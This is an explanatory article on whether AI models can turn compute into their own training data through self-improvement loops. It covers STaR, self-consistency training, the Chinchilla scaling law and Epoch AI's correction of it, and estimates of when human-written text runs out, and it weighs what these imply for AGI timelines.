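# Turning compute into training data: self-improvement loops and AGI timelines

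## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A data loop is a cycle in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces training data, developers train a model on that data, and the improved model produces the next batch. Some researchers and forecasters argue that, with such loops, AI progress can stop depending on human-written text. Computing power would then determine how fast AI improves and when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, arrives.

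In one round, a language model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives 32,000 solutions. A program discards every solution whose final answer does not match the known one. Developers train the model on at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not crowd out hard ones. The trained model then attempts the problems again. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues ran this procedure at Google DeepMind with PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). A single round on 1,000 competition problems brought a significant gain. With the full set of 7,500 problems, the larger model solved 41% of unseen test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third.

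### Basic concepts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into a prediction. To train the model, a program feeds in an example, measures the error in the model's prediction, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold patterns that also help predict texts the model has never processed.

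Models read and write text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The claim depends on both uses of compute, because a developer can run a model, store the text it writes, and then use more compute to train on that text.

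Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

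The mathematics cycle is related to RL but simpler. Singh and colleagues write its training goal as maximising the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is a problem, y is a solution the model produced, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that solution, and r is the score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong solutions add nothing to the average, so maximising it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct ones. Standard RL updates the model continually and draws each new attempt from the latest version, whereas Singh and colleagues collected a whole batch of attempts from one fixed version before training.

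Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or selected. A checker is whatever determines which generated answers developers keep. In the mathematics cycle, it is a comparison with a known answer. Elsewhere, it may be a proof checker, tests for a computer program, a vote among the model's answers, or another model.

### The argument in six steps

1. Human-written data limits training. Developers need more good text than people produce.
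2. Developers can turn compute into useful data, by running models and keeping the better part of the output.
3. A model trained on that data produces better data than the model before it.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from round to round, and they reach beyond the tasks that a program can check.
5. Compute therefore becomes the limiting input, the one whose increase would speed progress most.
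6. AGI timelines therefore follow the growth of compute.

Minqi Jiang, then a researcher at Meta AI, published an early and full version of the first half of the claim in 2023, after several 2022 papers had run such loops on a small scale. In *Software²*, an essay in The Gradient, he argued that the quality of training data limits how general large models become, and that learning plateaus unless the system keeps seeking new and informative data. He proposed systems that search for their own training tasks and so become more general without a fixed end point. In his account, such a system would still need input from the outside world. His example is a web assistant that practises on simulated web pages, which need regular updates from real ones. If learning stalls, people change the specification from which the system generates its tasks.

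Each step can be true while a later one is false. Human text may run short while generated text proves a poor substitute, and data would then keep limiting progress however many chips a company owns. Compute may also yield useful data even when human text is plentiful, and compute might then limit progress simply because data was never scarce.

A batch of generated data may improve a model once without making that model a better source of data. Singh and colleagues tested this by drawing three times as many solutions from the original model and training on them in a single round. This scored 40.3%, against 41.9% for three rounds in which each improved model wrote the next batch. That favours the third step by only 1.6 percentage points, and the team saw signs of chance variation in its fine-tuning that it lacked the resources to measure. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a test in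 which a model of 4 billion weights wrote its own programming tasks and an interpreter, the software that executes programs, supplied the correct answers. The model improved, both when it wrote the tasks as it trained and when its untrained original kept writing them. Each writer gave the better result in one of the experiment's two repetitions, so the test did not settle whether training made the model a better author of tasks.

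Gains can also fade or reverse over several rounds. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran five rounds on school-level word problems, again with a model of 4 billion weights. With no checker, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.1% in the first round, then fell to 73.2% by the fifth. With a check on final answers, it peaked at 86.6% in the third round and then fell slightly. A stricter check, which also recomputed the arithmetic inside each solution, kept accuracy rising to 91.0%. These results cover one small model and one kind of problem, but they show why a first-round gain is weak evidence about later rounds.

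The fourth step also requires that the gains spread to other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, where a program can verify a model's solutions, from creative writing, strategic planning and the generation of scientific hypotheses. In the latter fields, synthetic data risks model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety that occurs when successive models are trained on the unselected output of earlier ones. A loop might therefore improve models at mathematics for years without improving them at most cognitive work. Supporters such as Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, answer that a system which quickly masters many digital tasks has probably acquired a general way of learning. Davidson takes this view in Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. In the same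 article, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster on AI, expects that models will need vast amounts of recorded expert work in each field. The two disagree about how far learning transfers between fields, and results in mathematics alone cannot settle that.

Even if the data loop works and the gains spread, compute may not be the limiting input. The loop also needs problems worth attempting and checkers that are hard to fool, and people currently supply many of both. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for RL, told Transformer that human expertise severely limits his firm's output. He said that tasks that train models to resist malicious instructions need specialists in such attacks, and that few are available to hire.

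The last step, from compute to dates, also requires an estimate of how much compute AGI takes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, splits forecasting into how much compute will exist at a given time and what capabilities that compute will yield. The report treats the supply of compute as the more tractable half because its growth has been fairly steady, with the compute in the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year over the last decade. It describes the resulting capabilities as hard to predict. Someone may therefore accept that compute limits progress and still have no date for AGI.

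### Distillation, the research loop and self-rewriting systems

Distillation also trains a model on a model's output. Developers usually fine-tune a weaker model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In a side experiment by Singh and colleagues, the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own. But the best existing model gains nothing from teaching a weaker one, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, although it can spread advanced capabilities quickly and cheaply.

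The data loop gets around this by using the student model as its own teacher. A model gives better answers when it can make many attempts, search among them and discard failures than when it answers once. Training it on the selected answers moves some of that advantage into its weights. Genewein and colleagues compare this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero used its current network to guide a search for good moves, trained the network on what the search found, and then searched again with the improved network.

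A research loop is a cycle in which AI systems do AI research and so help to build better AI systems. It produces improved methods, such as a training algorithm that reaches the same capability with less compute. The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) centres on this loop, in which more efficient algorithms give more capable AI systems, and more capable systems find further efficiencies sooner. It treats data as a separate input, which grows when capable systems raise economic output or a firm's revenue and the money pays for more data. The data loop, in which a model writes its own training text, works differently, so the paper's estimates of the research loop do not carry over to it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a whole research and development system. The system's behaviour depends on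 how much an improvement raises later research productivity, how long that effect takes to arrive, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Writers often call both cycles "recursive self-improvement", and the phrase's meaning varies in other ways too. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has noted that some people use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to later improvements. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement that happens without people.

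An older idea is an AI that rewrites its own design. Its purest form is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is subject to the limits that Gödel's incompleteness theorems place on formal proof. They call improvement through code and blueprints "genetic" and improvement through data "memetic", by analogy with biological and cultural evolution.

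A data loop can leave the model's design unchanged. Singh and colleagues started the training in every round from the same original weights, so each round affected the next only through the stored solutions. In practice the processes mix. For example, an AI system that devises a better way to generate training problems is doing research, and its method feeds a data loop.

### Weak, middle and strong versions

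The weak version of the claim is that synthetic data helps. The evidence for this is already solid on tasks with a good checker. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on about 5,000 problems, one with a human-written solution to each problem and the other with a model-written solution to each. The second copy scored higher. The weak version needs only the second step of the argument, and someone can accept it while expecting AI progress to stall.

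In the middle version of the claim, synthetic data replaces human data, so progress can continue when new human text no longer suffices. Genewein and colleagues come close to this when they write that a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it if developers can scale up generated data, simulation and interaction at about the pace of compute. The scope of the claim depends on which human contributions are replaced. In the mathematics cycle, the model replaced people as writers of solutions, but people had still written the problems, the reference answers and the text on which Google had pre-trained the model. A loop that also generates its own problems and judges its own answers would replace far more, and success at writing solutions does not show that such a loop would work.

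In the strong version of the claim, the loop causes acceleration, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. Supporters, as Transformer describes their view, expect AI systems to automate their own research first, then generate the data and practice environments for their successors, and surpass people within months. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up progress in capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They roughly estimate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and rising. Their estimate concerns the research loop, and they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

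The six steps end with compute as the limiting input, so they do not lead to the strong version. When compute is the limit, better data brings little extra progress until more chips arrive. For progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, every round would have to increase what a given amount of compute can achieve by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further gains.

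## Whether human-written text is running out

The argument's first step, that developers need more good text than people produce, rests on training compute growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that training compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only about 3%. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a formula for estimating how much text that extra compute calls for.

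### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's accuracy from the resources that go into it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models ranged from 70 million to more than 16 billion weights. The team fitted this formula to the results:

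L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.
- N is the number of weights in the model, which researchers also call parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
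- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text. B and β play the same roles for data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, A/N^α is about 0.08 and B/D^β is about 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next token. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would remove only the 0.08, because reducing the 0.16 requires more text.

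Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many weights as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. By the published constants, the data term for 300 billion tokens is 0.25, so even an infinitely large model trained on that much text would have done very slightly worse than Chinchilla.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. If compute grows fourfold each year, the amount of text should therefore roughly double each year. Earlier guidance from OpenAI had implied that a tenfold increase in compute called for only 1.8 times as many tokens.

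In July 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, wrote an essay called "chinchilla's wild implications", which used the constants published in the Chinchilla paper to argue that training data would soon become the main obstacle to better language models. It became the best-known statement of the idea that AI was running out of data.

### Epoch AI's replication

The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph. They fitted the same formula to these points and obtained a much larger B and a higher β. The last three rows below come from putting each set of constants into the formula.

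| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Size term, 70 billion weights | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Data term, 300 billion tokens | 0.251 | 0.132 |

With the new constants, Chinchilla's two terms are nearly equal, and making the model infinitely large would remove about half of the avoidable loss instead of a third. The comparison with Gopher also reverses, because an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of about 1.95, lower than the 1.97 that the new constants give for Chinchilla.

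Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to two causes. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because DeepMind had averaged the errors of its runs instead of adding them up. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight. The new constants give about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods and Chinchilla itself.

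In an online summary, Besiroglu and colleagues list nostalgebraist's essay among the works that relied on the faulty constants. The correction undermines the claim that data mattered far more than model size in 2022. The case for a coming shortage largely holds, because model size and the amount of training text should still grow together, so demand for text still roughly doubles each year.

Even the new constants are uncertain. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits of the same formula to models trained on Wikipedia. Two ways of choosing the model sizes and token counts gave values for A of about 4.3 million and 239. The form of the law may also need to change. In one collection of experiments in *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which size and data interact had less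 than half the error of the Chinchilla formula when predicting runs with more data. If size and data interact, no one can cleanly separate the loss due to each.

### Estimates of the stock of text

Epoch AI's first projection, in November 2022, compared the growth of training datasets with the growth of available text. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality English text in 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The projection assumed unchanged trends and no major gains in data efficiency, assumptions they called unrealistic. In an informal poll, Epoch staff gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

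In 2024, Epoch AI moved its median date for running out of human-written text to 2028. Its summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for the change. The 2022 projection had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Others found that models could be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

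The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the stock of text from the number of web pages. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It also estimates that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Epoch AI's summary, which allows for training on the same text more than once, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

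The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The projection therefore gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. They would run out sooner if they trained smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes the finished models cheaper to run. Using five times the recommended number of tokens per weight moves the date to 2027, and 100 times moves it to 2025. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights used ten times the recommended ratio.

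Writers in 2026 still rely on the 2024 estimate. Yao (姚, 2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, repeats its range of 2026 to 2032. If datasets kept growing at the historical rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would hold about 58 trillion in 2026, around a fifth of the effective stock. This figure is an extrapolation, since leading developers often keep their dataset sizes secret. But it fits poorly with Elon Musk's statement, reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, that AI training had already used up essentially all human knowledge.

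Villalobos and colleagues also considered other sources of human text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but adding this text to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would violate people's privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. Paying people to write would be expensive. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

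Developers could also keep enlarging their models without adding text. Epoch AI calculated that this would bring at most the same gain as about a hundredfold increase in compute under the normal recipe, after which progress would level off. That calculation used the faulty 2022 constants, but the replication's constants give a similar figure of about 80-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, either figure equals a little over three years of growth, although achieving the full gain would take an infinitely large model.

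### Reading the same text repeatedly

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text once, although Chinchilla itself departed from this slightly, with 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia text. Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition systematically in 2023. According to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, after which the gains from further passes fell quickly. Under their formula, repetition is equivalent to having at most 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues capped the figure at 5 in their own estimate, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

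Kim and colleagues found that repeating the data too many times eventually raised the loss, whereas the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues predicts that the loss keeps falling indefinitely, though ever more slowly. The results differ because Muennighoff and colleagues, as they acknowledged, removed most of the runs in which repetition did harm before fitting their formula.

### Pre-training with unlimited compute

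Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how good a model can become if the amount of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text, which let them use far more compute per token than developers normally do. They measured loss on separate text from the same source.

The first experiments used the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both steps eventually led to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this approach was 3.75.

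Regularisation is a family of methods that discourage memorisation. The team used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, loss fell consistently as models grew, following the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. By this curve, an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

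The team then trained ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are averaged. The models learn from the same text but start from different random weights and read the text in a different order, so they tend to pick up different patterns. The estimated limit was 3.27 for an ensemble of models with 300 million weights, and 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew indefinitely. The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

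The figure of 5.17 is for infinitely large models, which no one can train. The best ensemble the team built had five models of 1.4 billion weights each, and using it was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. If each model was trained on the text 16 times, as the team's settings imply, the ensemble used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens.

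Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every member has to process each request. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation. They had an ensemble of eight small models write new text, then trained a single small model from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original. It reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. Distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that model.

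In another test, a single model wrote the extra text for a new model of the same size. The new model did better than its teacher, with a loss that roughly matched the 3.43 limit for a regularised model of infinite size. The teacher had been trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so the extra text added no new information about the world, but it helped the new model learn more from the original text. The result covers one round of generation, with the original text still included in the training data.

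The gains carried over to practical tasks. The team continued training Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained with the usual settings on all 73 billion tokens.

Whether such gains hold at the scale of the largest models is unknown. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a roughly constant advantage, though they describe these fits as noisy. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 9,000 times as many. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million weights on repeated and paraphrased text and found that compute became a poorer substitute for new text as models and datasets grew.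 They did not test the same methods as Kim and colleagues, so the findings can both be correct.

If demand for text doubles every year, using text five times as efficiently would delay a shortage by only a little over two years. Delaying it longer would require further improvements in method.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two collections of text with the same number of tokens can differ in repetition, difficulty and coverage. Quantity is the number of distinct tokens, quality is how much a model improves from training on a given number of them, and coverage is the range of subjects, languages and kinds of work that the text deals with.

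Judging by estimates of the total stock, human-written text is probably not yet in short supply in 2026. But developers can obtain less than the full stock because owners increasingly restrict access. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block the programs AI companies use to collect text, and that Reddit receives around $60 million a year for access to its discussions.

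High-quality text is scarcer, and developers pay for it. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Filtering can raise the quality of web text, but only by discarding most of it. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of a collection will much sooner reach the point where repeating the text stops helping.

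Human-written text is most clearly scarce in some languages and specialist fields. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Yao writes that public text contains too little specialist knowledge of medicine, law, industry and precision manufacturing. Much skilled work also leaves no public written record.

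Filling such a gap can take little data, but experts have to provide it. Yao describes a project in which the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Snorkel AI, a training-data company, built a model to identify patients with HER2-positive cancer. Clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, and the team refined the labelling against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The model was 93% accurate. The 3,200 records are a negligible amount of text by pre-training standards, but no amount of ordinary web text would have replaced them.

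Repetition, regularisation and ensembles help a model learn more from a fixed stock of text, so they can offset a shortage of text, but they cannot supply facts that the text never contained. To get those facts, developers need new records from people or a way of generating data that draws on something beyond the existing text, such as an experiment or a program that can test an answer.

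## How the claim was understood in 2022

The parts of the argument appeared separately in 2022. Two papers reported that a language model could learn from its own worked solutions, and readers disagreed about where the improvement came from. Forecasters who expected AGI within about a decade mostly relied on other evidence.

### STaR

A language model solves more problems when it writes out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Training a model to do this well required large collections of worked solutions, which people had to write at considerable expense. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published in March, had the model write them. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The team, from Stanford University and Google, used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, and sets of questions with known answers. Each round had four stages:

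1. The model reads about ten worked examples and then attempts each question, writing its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer.
3. For each question the model missed, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program stores this reasoning without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
4. The team trains the original GPT-J on all the stored reasoning, and the resulting model starts the next round.

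The team repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising. They added the third stage because a model learns nothing from questions it fails, so the basic loop stops improving once the model solves no new questions. Giving the model the answer as a hint makes the search easier, since it only has to find reasoning that fits that answer.

The first test was addition. Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, even with worked examples. One round of training raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. A copy trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning reached 76.3%. When the team later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never practised.

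On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training GPT-J directly on the correct answers gave 60%. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73% after direct training. People score 89%.

GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems, was much harder for the model. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7% over 36 rounds without hints and ten more with them, but the hints barely helped. The loop levelled off with stored solutions for only 28.7% of the training questions.

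The program checked only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right about 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning passes the check. In some of the stored solutions, the model just asserted that the question implied its answer. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more random to collect more correct answers, the trained model got worse because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The method also needs a model that already has some ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition.

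People had supplied the questions and the answer key. Near the end of the paper, the team suggested replacing the key by having the model answer each question several times and treating the most common answer as correct.

### Learning without an answer key

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) at Google and the University of Illinois built a method on this kind of vote. They had PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, write 32 solutions to each training question, with enough randomness that the solutions differed. A program took the most common final answer as correct and kept every solution that reached it.

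One of the paper's examples is a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four main courses at $20 each and a 20% tip. Two of three sample solutions get $108. The third leaves out the appetiser and gets $96, so the program discards it. The program never checks solutions against the true answer, so it would have kept the wrong ones if most had contained the same mistake.

The method works only if the vote is usually right. On the GSM8K training questions, larger majorities were more often correct, so wrong answers that won the vote tended to contribute fewer training examples than right ones. For example, a right answer shared by 30 of 32 solutions adds 30 good examples, while a wrong answer that wins with ten adds only ten bad ones.

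The team turned each stored solution into four training examples, which varied in whether they included the reasoning or only the answer, and in whether they came with worked examples. They then fine-tuned PaLM on all of them. The abstract gives results for four tests. DROP consists of reading-comprehension questions that involve counting or arithmetic, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and ANLI-A3 asks whether one statement follows from another. The table shows the model's accuracy with a single answer and with the most common of many answers.

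| Test | One answer, before | One answer, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

The abstract reports accuracy with voting, so the paper's best-known result is the rise on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%. The single-answer results show the effect of training more clearly. On GSM8K, the trained model did almost as well with one answer as the original had done with a vote, so training had moved most of the benefit of voting into the weights. The written reasoning was important to this, because single-answer accuracy rose to only 61.6% when the team trained PaLM on the winning answers alone.

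The team also trained one copy of PaLM on questions from six tests and tried it on six others. Its scores rose on all six of the other tests, by between 1 and about 10 percentage points. All twelve tests consisted of short questions with definite answers, so this is evidence of transfer among similar tasks.

Huang and colleagues also found that PaLM could improve by training on questions it had written itself, though human-written questions were clearly better. They gave the model ten real GSM8K questions in random order, let it continue the list with new ones, and kept those on which its answers largely agreed. Training on these raised accuracy with voting from 74.4% to 78.1%, about half the gain from the real training questions. Single-answer accuracy rose to 66.2%, compared with 73.5% after training on the real ones.

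Huang and colleagues got all of these results from a single round of generation and training, without an answer key. *STaR* ran many rounds but used a key, so neither paper tested a loop that ran repeatedly without one.

### Other loops in 2022

*Evolution through Large Models*, by researchers at OpenAI, combined a language model with an evolutionary search. The model proposed changes to programs that describe simple walking robots, and a physics simulation measured how well each robot moved. The search produced many working designs, and the team used these to train a model that could design robots on request. The loop's feedback came from the simulation and did not depend on human examples.

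In July, Haluptzok and colleagues at Microsoft Research and MIT had language models write programming puzzles for other models. Running the code showed whether a solution worked. According to *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of 2022, models trained on these puzzles became much better at solving them.

Two projects from December trained models to respond to people, a task where no program can verify the answers. In Constitutional AI, researchers at Anthropic replaced some human feedback with a language model's judgements, guided by written principles. In Self-Instruct, researchers from several universities used a language model to write examples of instructions and responses, filtered them, and trained a model on the remaining examples to follow instructions better. Both projects aimed to improve the behaviour of a model that had already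 learned from human text, and both reduced the amount of text or feedback that people had to provide.

*A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* has eleven entries. Five of them, including *STaR* and the paper by Huang and colleagues, concern models that produce training data or feedback for models. Most of the rest concern AI that helps design chips, speed up calculations or write code, and so belong to the research loop. The list does not separate the two kinds. It notes that using a model's output to improve models had become common and would probably continue.

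### How readers interpreted the results

Huang and colleagues first released their paper anonymously for peer review at the end of September. Forum readers who discussed it in October soon guessed that a model with 540 billion weights came from Google.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "mindblowing" in *Import AI 308*, the 31 October issue of his newsletter. He described the method as self-bootstrapping, because the model improved using only its own abilities. He also saw a sign of what he called a capabilities overhang. He thought existing models were much more powerful than they appeared, and that researchers mostly needed to find ways to draw this power out.

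Those two descriptions imply different limits on the data loop. If training brings out ability that a model already has, the gains end once all of that ability has been brought out. Self-bootstrapping suggests a process that could continue. Clark's headline referred to "recursively self-improving" language models, but the experiment he described was not recursive, because the improved model never wrote data for a successor.

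The LessWrong thread *Large Language Models Can Self-improve*, which took its title from the paper, contains the fullest discussion from the time. One commenter connected the result to the Chinchilla scaling law, which seemed to favour companies with huge private datasets. The commenter argued that if models could produce their own data, companies such as Anthropic could compete without owning the equivalent of YouTube or Facebook Messenger.

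The experiment gave little support for that. The problem raised by Chinchilla was a shortage of text for pre-training, and Huang and colleagues had generated far too little text to affect it. The GSM8K training set has 7,473 questions. With 32 solutions per question and a limit of 256 tokens per solution, PaLM could have generated at most about 61 million tokens for it. Chinchilla was trained on roughly 23,000 times as many. The result did suggest that companies could pay people for fewer worked solutions, as another commenter in the thread concluded.

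A critic in the thread objected that the paper had given a new name to semi-supervised learning. In these older methods, a model learns from examples with known answers, then labels more examples itself and trains on those labels. The critic pointed to image classifiers from 2019, and others mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which had trained partly on its own most confident predictions. Another commenter replied that Huang and colleagues had used no known answers in training, so the term did not strictly fit.

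The criticism is partly right. Huang and colleagues describe their method as related to self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, and they cite a survey of the field. They added written reasoning and the vote. However, the critic mistakenly believed that the paper had selected explanations by checking them against correct answers, which is the method used in *STaR*.

Another reader argued that the vote must have worked by making what the model had already learned more consistent, since the model received no new information about the world. A model that answers a problem correctly in 20 attempts and incorrectly in 12 is inconsistent, and training removes some of that inconsistency. The reader thought that making a roughly accurate picture of the world more consistent would very probably make it more accurate.

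Others pointed out how this could fail. One compared the method to a schoolchild who practises whatever skills feel reliable without checking whether they are mathematically correct. Such a child might neglect weak areas or reinforce bad habits. Another mentioned people who develop elaborate but false theories of physics because they cannot judge their own work. In mathematics, though, a person can learn alone by checking each proof. The danger is greatest for errors the model makes consistently, because a vote removes only the errors on which its attempts disagree.

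One commenter looked for evidence of repeated improvement and found none. The commenter reasoned that if the process needed no people, even the smaller gain from self-generated questions might be valuable, because a developer could run it again. Another noted that safety researchers in the 2010s had used "self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own design. The meaning has since shifted towards repetition. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, defines self-improvement as an iterative process and excludes one-off refinements, so the October 2022 experiment would not count under its definition.

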